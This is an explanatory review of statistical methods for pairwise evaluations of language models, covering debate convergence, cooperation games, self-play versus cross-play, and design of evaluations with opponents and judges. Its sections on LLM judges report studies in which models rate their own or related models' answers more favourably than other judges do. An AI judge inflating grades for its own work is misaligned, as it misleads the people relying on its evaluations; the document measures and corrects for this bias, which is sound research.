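*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) measures how far models move towards each other in debates. Two models argued opposite sides of a controversial topic for 20 turns. The researchers converted each reply into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers chosen so that similar texts have similar lists. Each model's baseline was its last replies in debates with a copy of itself.

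Suppose all the replies lay on a line, with A's self-play debates ending at 0 and B's at 10. When the two debate each other, A ends at 2 and B at 5. A's pull towards its partner is 0.2, and B's is 0.5. A's dominance is B's pull minus A's, or 0.3. Contraction is the proportion by which the gap shrinks, here 70 per cent (from 10 to 3). On a line, contraction equals the sum of the two pulls as long as the models don't pass each other.

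Average contraction in the experiment was 23.6 per cent, although the published model averages imply that the two pulls in a pair add up to about 0.91. The two figures differ because the replies also moved sideways, away from the line between the two baselines. Most of this sideways movement was no larger than the normal variation between a model's debates on different topics.

The pull is probably somewhat overestimated. A's self-play endpoint includes quirks of that debate, which neither B's endpoint nor A's next debate will repeat. A's new reply will therefore look slightly more like B's even if B had no influence. If these quirks accounted for a quarter of the squared distance between the endpoints, A would show a pull of about 0.25 towards a partner it ignored. Ko and Geiping compare the sideways movement, but not the pull, with a baseline of this kind. Dominance is less affected because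 it is the difference between the two pulls.

A's dominance over B is the negative of B's over A, so it has the same form as a zero-sum score. Six of the seven models formed a full round robin, and the row-sum formula for such scores gives these average strengths, which the paper doesn't report:

| Model | Average dominance strength |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | +0.31 |
| Qwen 3.5 | +0.18 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.02 |
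| Gemini Flash | −0.11 |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.15 |
| Nemotron | −0.21 |

Differences between these strengths account for 84 per cent of the sum of squared dominance scores. The remaining 16 per cent is several times larger than we would expect from the published intervals if there were no pair effects. For example, Gemini Flash dominated Grok by 0.33, while their average strengths predict only 0.04. But the intervals come from resampling topics, and all of a model's scores rely on the same self-play debates, so this is suggestive evidence and not a formal test.

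The seventh model, GPT-4.1 nano, had the largest pull (0.67), and Ko and Geiping call it especially malleable. However, it debated only GPT-4o mini, so its pull could also reflect GPT-4o mini's influence or something particular to the pairing.

The researchers also used a language model to score the style of each reply. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself more than any other model did, and its partners did so more with Haiku than with copies of themselves. Averaged over partners, this increase resembles a partner effect, but its baseline is self-play rather than the partners' average across other models.

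### How much variation does the partner explain?

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) estimated the partner's share of the variation directly. In its game, six players each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, an average of 20 per player, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with a known probability.

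In one part of the experiment, each model played with five identical scripts that always contributed 0, always 2 or always 4. For four of the five models, the script type explained between 69 and 92 per cent of the variation in the model's total contribution. The probability of catastrophe and its interaction with the script explained at most 5 per cent. For a player that always maximised its expected payoff, the probability would have explained half of the variation.

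These percentages are not the partner variances of the social relations model, because each concerns a single model and the researchers chose scripts that were as different as possible. Partners that behaved more alike would have explained less of the variation. The percentages also don't show whether a model responded sensibly. Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed about 8 units when its partners gave nothing and 15 when they always gave 4, compared with about 21 in self-play. Contributing nothing would have been best in both scripted cases, since the target was impossible to reach when partners gave nothing and was reached without the model's help when they always gave 4.

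### What self-play predicts

Affonso compares each model's cooperation in self-play with its average cooperation with other models (cross-play). For most of the 16 models, the self-play rate was similar or higher, and Affonso describes it as an upper bound on their cross-play rate. This makes sense for models that return cooperation, because a copy will usually return it too, while another model may not. But the bound gives little information about how much a model will cooperate with a particular partner.

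The next table gives examples from Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, the bilateral-trade study, and Huynh and colleagues. The buyers' cross-play averages exclude self-play, which the published averages include.

| Score | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B: cooperation | 100% | 100% with either Qwen model, at most 5% with Llama-3-8B |
| GPT-4.1 as seller: loss-making deals | 0% | 11.5% with o3, 0% with the others |
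| o3 as buyer: share of the gains | 32% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 as buyer: share of the gains | 48.5% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite: groups that reach the target | 100% | 37% with one Qwen3-235B player |

Self-play ranks the two buyers in the wrong order. The buyer's and seller's shares add up to 100 per cent, so a strong buyer that is an even stronger seller gets a small share when it buys from a copy of itself.

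In the last row, five copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite supply 100 of the 120 units needed, because each almost always contributes exactly 2 per round. Qwen3-235B typically contributes 2 for nine rounds and then nothing, which brings the total to 118. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 usually succeed with the same partner because they contribute more than they need to. A 100 per cent success rate in self-play doesn't show whether a group has this margin.

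Averaging two self-play scores doesn't solve the problem either. In the prisoner's dilemma of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, the self-play distances were 2.00 for the larger models and 0.04 for Llama-3-8B. Averaging them gives a predicted distance of 1.02 when a larger model plays Llama-3-8B, but the actual distance was about 0.08. Cooperation lasts only if both players sustain it.

An additive model also fails to predict self-play. It fits the cross-play results almost perfectly, because every pairing of larger models scores 2.00 and every pairing with the small one scores about 0.08. But it predicts a distance of about −1.8 for the small model's self-play, and a distance can't be negative. Because only one of the four models defects, cross-play never pairs two defectors, so an evaluator needs the self-play result or a second defecting model to detect the misfit.

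### How partners adapt to each other

Self-play also reveals little about how a model adapts to its partners. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite played with copies of itself, 99.7 per cent of players contributed exactly 2 in every round. A player that always gives 2 and a player that matches the group's average would produce the same data, because the partners' contributions never vary. Mixed groups can distinguish these strategies. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed about 20 units in most of its self-play games, but only 10.5 when its five partners were copies of Grok 4.20, which contributes far more than necessary. Huynh and colleagues note that they didn't randomise the partners' opening moves, so they can't tell which of the partners' actions caused the change.

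*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) examines how players adapt from one choice to the next in a foraging task. Players choose among nine numbered locations, where higher numbers bring greater rewards but a greater risk of attack. They first play alone, then in pairs whose joint location is the midpoint of the two choices. The study compared 764 people with 800 agents, all running on Llama-3.3-70B with prompts that made them risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking.

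Both human and AI pairs converged by about one location in total, but in different ways. A person who was two locations riskier than their partner tended to move back by about 0.7 on the next trial, while an agent tended to move back by about 0.15. People also responded to their partner's previous move. For agents, the estimated response was −0.016, with a standard error of 0.010, so the study found no clear evidence of reciprocity.

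Okada and colleagues also report that the more cautious agent in a pair compromised more than the bolder one (0.67 locations compared with 0.36), while among people the bolder member compromised more (0.54 compared with 0.34). A pair's average location changes by half the difference between its members' movements, so agents became slightly bolder in pairs, by about 0.15 locations, and people slightly more cautious, by about 0.1. Influence between partners could cause such a shift, but so could the doubled rewards and losses in the paired phase or the players' longer experience of the task.

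The researchers clustered the standard errors for this comparison by pair. All 800 agents ran on one model, so the results don't show whether other models adapt in the same way.

When models respond to each other, even a fixed policy's cooperation rate depends on the partner. Suppose a model always cooperates in the first round, then follows Opus's response rates from Affonso's experiment. Over ten rounds, it would cooperate 94 per cent of the time with a partner that always cooperates and 14 per cent with one that always defects. With a copy of itself, it would cooperate 76 per cent of the time, because an occasional defection makes further defections more likely. With a partner that followed GPT-5 Nano's rates, it would cooperate 15 per cent of the time. GPT-5 Nano would cooperate about 1 per cent of the time with either partner.

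This feedback also makes it hard to use a partner's behaviour as an explanatory variable. If A cooperates more when B does, A may be responding to B, B may be responding to A, or both. Okada and colleagues ran a regression much like an actor–partner model. It used the weights that a player and its partner gave to each other's preferences to predict how much more credit the player claimed for successes than blame for failures. For agents, the coefficients were −0.014 for the player's own weight and −0.018 for its partner's, compared with −0.095 and −0.031 for people.

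However, the researchers estimated these weights largely from the pair's shared trials, where each player's choices could already reflect the other's. The partner's weight is therefore partly a result of the interaction, so its coefficient can't be read as the effect of a trait the partner had beforehand. The personality prompts don't have this problem because the researchers fixed them before the agents interacted.

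## What changes when one AI system grades another?

When language models grade each other's answers, the grades form a round-robin table with a row for each judge and a column for each candidate. In the social relations model, the judge is the actor and the candidate is the partner. The actor effect a_i is judge i's general leniency, or severity if negative, and the partner effect b_j is the quality of candidate j that the judges agree on. The pair effect g_ij is judge i's additional leniency toward candidate j in particular. Self-preference is a positive pair effect on the diagonal, where a model grades its own answers. Family preference is a positive pair effect between related models, and it appears in blocks around the diagonal if the table lists those models side by side.

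In grading, unlike in negotiation, the candidate finishes its answer before any judge reads it, so every judge can grade the same text.

### Separating self-preference from quality

Suppose three models, A, B and C, grade their own and each other's answers out of 10. A writes the best answers and C writes the worst. B is the most lenient judge and C is the harshest. Only B and C add a point when they grade their own answers.

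| Judge | A's answers | B's answers | C's answers | Own grade minus its grades for others | Own grade minus other judges' grades for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 8 | 6 | 4 | +3 | 0 |
| **B** | 9 | 8 | 5 | +1 | +2.5 |
| **C** | 7 | 5 | 4 | −2 | −0.5 |

The first gap compares grades along a row. It removes the judge's leniency but not the candidates' quality, so A looks the most biased although it is the only unbiased judge. The second gap compares grades down a column. It removes quality but not leniency, which exaggerates B's bias and hides C's. Removing both takes four terms:

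self-preference = own grade − the judge's average grade for others − other judges' average grade for it + average grade between the other models

For C, this is 4 − 6 − 4.5 + 7.5 = +1, where 7.5 is the average of A's grade for B and B's grade for A. With any number of models, the formula gives the model's diagonal grade minus its self-play prediction, μ + a_i + b_i.

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of the row problem. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3 per cent of the time. The pooled verdicts of three other models favoured Qwen's answers 54.5 per cent of the time, so Qwen slightly underrated its own answers, even though the 52.3 per cent alone looks like mild self-preference.

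### Judges that barely tell answers apart

The four-term formula assumes that all judges separate good answers from bad ones by the same margin. One judge doesn't in *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), where five models graded each other from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. Applying the formula to the published averages gives a self-preference of +1.69 points for Qwen 2.5 7B, +0.80 for GPT-5.2, +0.36 for Gemini 3 Flash, +0.33 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and +0.23 for Llama 3.3 70B.

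Qwen's self-preference figure is misleading. As a judge, Qwen gave all five models between 7.87 and 8.02, and it rated Gemini's answers as highly as its own. The other judges gave Qwen's answers only 6.91 on average, so the formula predicts a low grade from Qwen too and counts the difference as self-preference. A judge that gives every model an 8 will seem to favour itself if its answers are weak and to undervalue itself if they are strong.

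The same problem may explain an extreme result from Chen and colleagues. When Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, compared its own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B, it chose its own 41.7 percentage points more often than the pooled verdicts did. A judge that chose at random would pick its own answers half the time, however poor they were.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, allow for this by giving each judge its own slope on a human reference score:

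judge's grade = δ_j + β_j × human score + γ_j (if the answer is its own) + λ (if a relative wrote it) + error

Here δ_j is the leniency of judge j, β_j measures how strongly its grades follow the human ones, and γ_j is its self-preference. For a judge that gives everyone the same grade, β_j and γ_j are both zero. The coefficient λ is family preference, with a separate value for each family. The full regression also has a constant for each aspect of quality.

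Nine older models answered 596 prompts, and three trained annotators scored each answer on six aspects, such as completeness and factual correctness. As judges, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, but comparable to a 0.02 gap between leading models whose average grades mostly lay between 0.90 and 1.

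Human scores also contain errors. All three annotators gave the same score 81 per cent of the time, but most scores were high, so much of that agreement would be expected by chance. After allowing for chance, agreement was low (0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect). If half of the variation in the human scores is noise, the regression removes only about half of any true difference in quality. A judge whose answers are truly 0.04 better would then appear to have a self-preference of 0.02.

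### An effect that varies between judges

Self-preference may also vary between judges, which limits what an average can show. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied ten models on a task with no writing style to recognise. Each model made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. Each model then rated all 300 selections three times on a seven-point scale, without being told which model had made them.

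The regression has crossed random intercepts, meaning a separate random shift for each judge, each selecting model and each selection. The judge and selecting-model shifts correspond to the actor and partner effects. A single self-preference coefficient for all ten judges was estimated at +0.18 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.13 to 0.23.

When Chae and colleagues let the effect vary by judge, the estimate stayed the same but the interval widened to −0.08 to 0.44. The effect had a standard deviation of 0.41 between judges. With ten judges, this variation alone gives the average effect a standard error of 0.41/√10, or 0.13, which accounts for nearly the whole width of the new interval. Adding another 90,000 evaluations from the same judges to the study's 9,000 would hardly narrow the interval, while using forty judges would roughly halve its width.

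Chae and colleagues conclude that self-preference disappears once they control for quality and severity. The wider interval supports a weaker claim, because it includes an average effect of 0.4 points. If the effects are normally distributed, a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.41 would also imply that about a third of judges underrate their own work and many others clearly overrate it.

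Two of the ten judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, put at least 81 per cent of their ratings on two adjacent scores. Without these two judges, the average effect is 0.003. Like Qwen on MT-Bench, they could have produced the positive average simply by not giving lower scores to their own weak selections.

A second experiment tested whether what a judge is told about authorship affects its scores. The prompt described a selection either as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model, and the description was false half the time. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher, regardless of who made them.

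This regression again used one label effect for all judges, but results were also published for each judge. The effect was positive for all ten, from 0.19 to 0.65, and a t interval with judges as the units runs from 0.31 to 0.55. Ten judges are enough to establish the label effect because it varies much less between judges than self-preference does.

### Ranks instead of ratings

Ranking removes differences in leniency, because every judge assigns the same set of ranks. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote them. The main measure is a column comparison, which takes the average rank the other seven judges gave an answer and subtracts the rank given by the model that wrote it.

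On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. The difference was positive for all eight judges, ranging from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The published win rates and average ranks imply that Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at 4.7.

These values are hard to compare between models. Claude Opus 5 has a value of only 0.97, but the highest it could have had was about 1.0, because the other judges already ranked its answers at 2.0 on average. They ranked Qwen 3.8 27B's answers at 7.0. If Qwen had ranked answers at random, its own would have averaged 4.5 and its value would have been 2.5, so a little imprecision could explain its actual value of 0.32. Imprecision would have lowered Opus's value, so Opus is the more convincing case.

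The study's results also depend on the measure used. GPT-5.6 Terra rated its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, yet ranked them 2.22 positions higher. A harsh judge that favours itself produces this pattern, as model C did in the example. The share of competitors that a judge ranks below itself is a row comparison, so it mostly reflects the quality of the judge's own answers. This share was 99.4 per cent for Opus and 18.8 per cent for Qwen 3.8 27B.

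The published interval for the average, 1.18 to 1.26, treats the questions as a sample and the eight judges as a fixed list. A t interval that uses the judges as units runs from about 0.5 to 2.0, though it is approximate because each judge's value also depends on the other judges' ranks. The two OpenAI models have the two largest values. Using the four model families as units gives an interval of −0.3 to 2.7. The evidence is strong for these eight models but much less precise for other models.

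Judges also ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues point out that this average includes self-rankings, so it can't show on its own whether models favour their relatives. Combining it with the first average gives a rough answer. Let s be the advantage that an answer gets from its own author, and t the advantage it gets from the author's relative, both compared with judges from other families. Then:

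(s + t)/2 = 1.27

s − t/7 = 1.22

The second equation contains t/7 because the relative is one of the seven other judges. The solution is s ≈ 1.4 and t ≈ 1.2, so the models seem to favour their relatives' answers almost as much as their own. Shared style or shared standards would explain this better than a model recognising its own text.

### Family preference in zero-sum comparisons

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied family preference without having any model judge its own answers. Judges from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) made 9,312 judgments, comparing answers from every pair of families in both orders.

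Each comparison divides one unit of support between two candidates, so a judge's average support across the four families is always 50 per cent. As with rankings, this removes leniency, but it also creates an identification problem. If a judge gives its own family 62 per cent, the other three families must average 46 per cent. The row comparison is therefore always 4/3 × (support for its own family − 50). It contains no information beyond the judge's support for its own family, and that support combines the family's quality b_f with the judge's liking for it, g_ff:

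row gap = 4/3 × (b_f + g_ff)

To remove b_f, Awuni and colleagues hold the candidate family fixed and compare judges:

column gap = own judge's support − other judges' average support = 4/3 × g_ff

In the table, support is in per cent and the gaps are in percentage points. Small mismatches come from rounding.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from other judges | Row gap | Column gap |
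|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 54.4 | +16.0 | +7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 45.9 | +5.7 | +8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 50.9 | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | −0.4 | +7.6 |

The row gap mainly reflects quality, as it has a 0.95 correlation with the families' Bradley–Terry strengths. It makes Qwen look strongly biased and Yi unbiased, even though the column gap is the same for both.

The correction still doesn't fully show which judge is biased. Suppose the four families are equally good and only Qwen's judge is biased, giving Qwen 62 per cent and the others 46 each. Llama's judge gives Llama 50 per cent, but the other three judges give it an average of 48.7, so Llama's column gap is +1.3 even though its judge is fair. If each judge takes the extra support for its own family equally from the other three families, the published gaps correspond to biases of about 1.3 points for Llama's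 judge and 6 to 7 for each of the others, so the evidence against Llama's judge is weak.

Judges changed their verdict in 55.4 per cent of comparisons when the order of the answers was swapped. The researchers counted these comparisons as ties, which protects the result from position bias but also understates any real preference. On a subset of comparisons with human labels, adjusting for the humans' choices didn't weaken the family effect. Part of the effect may come from familiarity, since text from a judge's own family was more predictable to that judge. Adjusting for predictability reduced the family coefficient by 61 per cent, though this doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference.

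### What judge effects do to a benchmark score

Zhu and colleagues measure how much the choice of judge contributes to the error in a benchmark average. They split the variance of single grades for each candidate model into four components. For GPT-5.2 on MT-Bench, the components are 0.634 for differences between questions, 0.076 between repeated answers, 0.339 between judges, and 0.564 for the remainder.

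If one judge grades one answer to each of the 80 questions, averaging the grades divides every variance component by 80 except the judge component, which stays at 0.339. The total variance of the average is 0.355, and adding questions can't reduce the 95 per cent of it that comes from the choice of judge.

The judge component combines leniency with pair effects because it is calculated separately for each candidate. Based on the published averages, leniency accounts for about 61 per cent of the judge variance across the five candidates, and pair effects for 39 per cent. Pair effects, unlike leniency, don't cancel when a single judge compares several models. Their standard deviation is about 0.45 points, while the top three models are within 0.14 points of each other, so it is unsurprising that three different models came first depending on the judge.

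CyclicJudge assigns one judge to each answer, rotating through the judges until each has graded the same number of answers from each model. The judges' average differences then cancel. With five grades per question, the top model under rotation differed from the full panel's choice in 20 per cent of simulated evaluations, compared with 27 per cent when all five judges graded the same answer, 33 per cent with random judges and 51 per cent with a single judge throughout. With 50 grades per question, the rate fell to 0.2 per cent with rotation but was still about half with a single judge.

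Rotating the five judges reproduces their average, including their self-preference, because each model still gives itself a fifth of its grades. Estimating quality only from grades between different models reduces GPT-5.2's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 0.10 points to 0.01. Rotation also leaves uncertainty about how other judges would grade. If the five judges were a random sample, the choice of panel would give GPT-5.2's score a standard error of about 0.29.

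### Why the conclusions differ

Chae and colleagues found no significant self-preference on average, while Ansari and colleagues found it in every judge. The results differ partly because the studies model judge variation differently. In the last column of this table, the units are judges, except for Awuni and colleagues, where they are families.

| Study | Average preference | Published interval | Interval across judges or families |
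|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | 0.18 points out of 7 | 0.13 to 0.23 | −0.08 to 0.44 |
| Ansari and colleagues | 1.22 positions out of 8 | 1.18 to 1.26 | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Awuni and colleagues | 6.7 percentage points | 5.3 to 8.4 | 3 to 10 |

All three intervals become much wider, but only the first then includes zero. The tasks also differ, because Chae and colleagues removed all writing style, while medical answers keep their original style and formatting, which judges may favour.

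Ranking can also make a small preference look large. In the medical study, five of the eight models had average ranks between 3.4 and 4.6, so a slight preference could move an answer past several others. Sol's rise of 2.94 positions corresponded to a rating only 0.32 points higher than other judges gave.

The studies' results on labels also seem to conflict. In the first study, telling the judge that a selection was its own raised the selection's score. In the medical study, naming the author of every answer slightly reduced self-preference, by 0.09 positions, but the judge saw only a model name, which it may not have connected with itself.

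Reference scores affect what counts as bias. Ansari and colleagues and Awuni and colleagues measure quality mainly by how other judges rate the answers, so a preference shared by all the models counts as quality. If one judge is right and the rest are wrong, its accuracy counts as bias. Human scores can separate these cases, as in the regression by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, but only as far as the humans are accurate. The medical study's physician review isn't complete, so the study can't yet show whether the GPT judges overrate their own answers or the other judges underrate them.

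## How should a pairwise evaluation be designed and reported?

To learn how well a system does against opponents in general, an evaluator should usually include more opponents, with fewer encounters against each. In an example with 240 encounters in total, going from four opponents to 24 cuts the standard error from 6.3 points to 2.8.

### Opponents and encounters

Suppose system i meets K randomly chosen opponents, m times each. In the social relations model, its average score is μ + a_i, plus the average of the K opponents' partner and pair effects, plus the average of Km noise terms. Each opponent contributes only one partner effect b_j and one pair effect g_ij, however often the two systems meet. Therefore:

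variance of one system's average = (σ_b² + σ_g²)/K + σ_e²/(Km)

If systems A and B face the same opponents, each b_j appears in both averages and cancels out of the difference. The pair effects and noise remain, once for each system:

variance of the difference = 2[σ_g²/K + σ_e²/(Km)]

The second formula assumes that A's pair effects are uncorrelated with B's. If A and B are related models whose scores vary across opponents in similar ways, the estimate of their difference is more precise than the formula implies.

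The table uses σ_b² = 100, σ_g² = 50, σ_e² = 400 and 240 encounters per system.

| Opponents | Encounters with each | Standard error, one system | Difference, same opponents | Difference, separate opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 8.9 |
| 24 | 10 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 240 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

An analyst who treats the 240 scores as independent will report a standard error of about 1.5 for one system in all three designs, but this is only correct for the last. With four opponents, the resulting 95 per cent interval would contain the true value about 36 per cent of the time. Even unlimited encounters with the same four opponents would only reduce the standard error of the difference from 5.3 to 5.0. (For a claim about only those four opponents, extra encounters do help.)

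The analysis itself doesn't require the variances. For each opponent, the analyst subtracts B's average from A's, then analyzes the K differences using a t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. In the example, the margin of error is about 17 points with 4 opponents and 6 points with 24.

Adding an opponent may take more resources than running another encounter, for example if each opponent needs its own setup. If adding an opponent takes as many resources as c encounters, the best number of encounters per opponent for measuring one system is √(c × σ_e²/(σ_b² + σ_g²)). With c = 6, this is four encounters per opponent.

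In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) apply the formula for differences to ten open-weight models that played five two-player games, with 300 runs per pair. They calculate the smallest true gap that a 5 per cent test would detect 80 per cent of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. In the example above, this would be 15 points with four opponents and 8 with 24. The share of comparisons that exceeded the detectable gap stopped rising at about 150 runs per pair. This fits the formula, because more runs reduce only the noise, and any two of the ten models still share just eight opponents. With so few opponents, a t distribution would make the detectable gaps about a sixth larger than the published method does.

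Mammadli and colleagues also checked how many runs it takes to put 95 per cent of model pairs in the same order as all 300 runs do. It took 20 runs in a game where two firms choose how much to produce, and 200 in one where players divide a budget among battlefields. But the smaller samples come from the same match-ups as the full data, so this check can't show whether the order would hold against new opponents.

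### Planning from a pilot

Generalizability theory is the general method for this kind of planning. Researchers in educational measurement developed it for test scores that depend on the rater, the task and the occasion. Kishore (2026) explains its two stages in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*. The first, a generalizability study, is a pilot that combines every condition with every other to estimate how much variance each source contributes. The second, a decision study, uses these estimates to predict the error of other designs.

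The theory distinguishes absolute error, which includes everything that affects a score, from relative error, which excludes anything that shifts all scores equally. The formula for one system's average gives an absolute error. The formula for a difference between two systems gives twice the relative error, since the partner effects cancel.

Kishore illustrates the method with simulated ratings of 120 texts by three language models, using four prompts and five runs. The generalizability coefficient is the share of variance in the final scores that reflects real differences between the texts. It was 0.74 for a single rating, 0.78 for five runs of the same model and prompt, and 0.88 for four ratings spread over two models and two prompts. The ranking of designs depends on the variances Kishore chose for the simulation, so other evaluations need their own pilot study.

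A small pilot may estimate variances only roughly, though. With three models, Kishore's estimate of the variance in severity between models was 0.077, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Similarly, a pilot with four opponents can only show that the variance between opponents is between 0.3 and 14 times the estimate, even if it measures each opponent precisely. With 24 opponents, the range is 0.6 to 2 times the estimate.

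Generalizability theory usually assumes that the things being measured are separate from the conditions of measurement. In a round robin, the same systems serve as both, and the theory has no term for reciprocity. These differences don't affect the two formulas above, but estimating the error of the overall average across all systems still requires dyadic methods.

### Judges and test items

When language models grade answers, the judge takes the place of the opponent. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, gives the relative error variance of a system's average grade as:

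σ_si²/n_i + σ_sj²/n_j + σ_sij²/(n_i n_j) + σ_e²/(n_i n_j n_r)

The subscripts s, i and j stand for system, item and judge, and the n's are the numbers of items, judges and repeated runs. The variance of the judge-system pair effects, σ_sj², is divided only by the number of judges, so adding test items can't reduce that term. The same is true of the judge variance in CyclicJudge.

Anand estimated these variances from about 350,000 grades, using nine judges and, for most question sets, 42 systems. With one judge and 30 MT-Bench questions, a difference between two systems had to reach 0.63 points on a 0–5 scale to be significant. Using all 80 questions lowered this only to 0.54. For a budget of 120 grades per system, the best split was 30 questions, four judges and one run. A single run was best at every budget Anand examined.

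The median improvement in 60 published comparisons was 0.28 points, and all 17 improvements on MT-Bench were below Anand's threshold. Some of them may still be real. Many papers compare a model with a modified version of itself, and judges may react to both similarly, which would make the true threshold lower. The nine judges also included a deliberately weak model and an outdated one, which may have raised Anand's estimate. However, a true difference equal to his threshold would be significant only half the time. With 30 questions, a true difference would have to be 0.90 points to be detected 80 per cent of the time.

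Judges agreed much more when Anand asked them to choose the better of two answers instead of grading answers. The highest reliability that one judge could reach with unlimited items rose from 0.60 for MT-Bench grades to 0.986. However, this part of the study compared systems only with GPT-4o mini, so the result only covers rankings against that model. Systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first.

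Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows that intervals that ignore the choice of judge can become less reliable as matches are added. Three judges scored 4,676 Arena matches with five prompts each, and Messing treated the average over all 15 combinations as the true value. Intervals based on one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 matches. With 2,000 matches, they contained the true value only 78 per cent of the time, because the extra matches narrowed the interval around an estimate that still depended on one judge.

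### Shared questions and scenarios

Ordinary benchmarks have a similar structure, with questions in place of opponents. When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends calculating the difference on each question and computing the standard error from those differences. A hard question lowers both scores, so its difficulty cancels in the difference, as a partner effect does. If the two models' scores have equal variance and correlation r, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − r.

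At r = 0.5, this halves the variance. Miller's worked example reduces it by only a third because of an arithmetic error, so the number of questions needed to detect a 3-point difference should be about 730, not 969.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends this to any number of models, using a regression with an effect for each model and a random effect for each question. When six small models were tested on 1,497 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, five of the 15 pairwise differences were significant at the 5 per cent level, but only three remained significant after correction for the 15 tests. In a simulation with four equally good models, uncorrected tests found at least one false difference 19 per cent of the time.

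The regression needs a question effect. Mandujano Reyes first included only an effect for each of the 14 subjects, which gave a standard error of 1.57 percentage points for a difference. Adding the question effect reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from paired differences. But the regression has no term for a model being unusually good at one subject. A claim about new subjects requires either that term or paired differences with standard errors clustered by subject.

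Pairwise evaluations can use the same idea by giving every pair the same prompts or scenarios. In the poker tournament of *Game Arena*, each sequence of 100 hands is played twice, with the two models swapping seats and cards, which removes much of the luck of the deal. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) tests three simple game-playing algorithms against identical opponents, with the same starting setups and seats, so that only the algorithm changes. Sharing scenarios cancels out their difficulty but leaves in any particular strength a system has in one of them. Analysts should therefore resample whole scenarios when making claims about new ones.

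### Choosing a design and a method

The choice of pairings limits what an analyst can estimate. According to *A Dyadic IRT Model* (2019), separating actor and partner effects requires actors that meet several partners and partners that meet several actors. Estimating generalised reciprocity also requires the same system to appear as both actor and partner. A full round robin in which every system takes both roles meets all these conditions.

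A block design, which pairs every member of one group with every member of another, requires fewer pairs. With a panel of ten reference opponents, each new system adds only ten pairs, no matter how many systems the evaluator has already tested. Any two new systems then share all ten opponents rather than a single baseline.

| Question | Data to collect | Method | Main unit for the error bars |
|---|---|---|---|
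| Which system on a fixed list is better? | Every pair, in both positions | Bradley–Terry for contests or average scores otherwise, with a check for pair effects | Encounters, grouped by shared voter or prompt |
| How will a system do against new opponents? | Many opponents, the same for each system | Average for each opponent, then paired differences | Opponents |
| Does a trait of the systems affect scores? | Many systems, with the trait assigned at random if possible | Regression on own and partner traits, with dyadic-robust errors | Systems |
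| How much do judges differ, and does it change the ranking? | The same answers graded by every judge, some of them twice | Social relations model, or crossed judge and candidate effects if judges aren't candidates | Judges |

For the third question, a leave-one-system-out jackknife is safer with fewer than about 50 systems. An evaluation may need more than one row. For example, a negotiation benchmark could rank its ten models as a fixed list and separately estimate how each would do against new partners.

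### What to publish

Readers often want to answer a different question from the one the evaluators had in mind. They can do so if the evaluators publish the following:

- The full matrix of pairs, with the average score and the number of encounters in each cell. In *Game Arena*'s poker tournament, Grok 4 ranked third of ten models by winnings but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It beat GPT-5 mini in 90 per cent of their matches. GPT-5 mini lost so heavily overall that it added about 10.5 big blinds (the larger forced bet) per 100 hands to its opponents' averages, enough to change the sign of a middling model's result. Affonso publishes the number of trials for each model and game, but a count for each model and partner would also show which models faced different partners.
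- The score of every encounter, including replicates. *PACE* (2026) asks for the outcome on each item, or paired statistics, so that others can calculate the variance of a difference. Evaluators should also check that replicates are real. In Anand's study, the service that relayed requests to the judges at first returned stored copies for 99.8 per cent of repeated grades, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.
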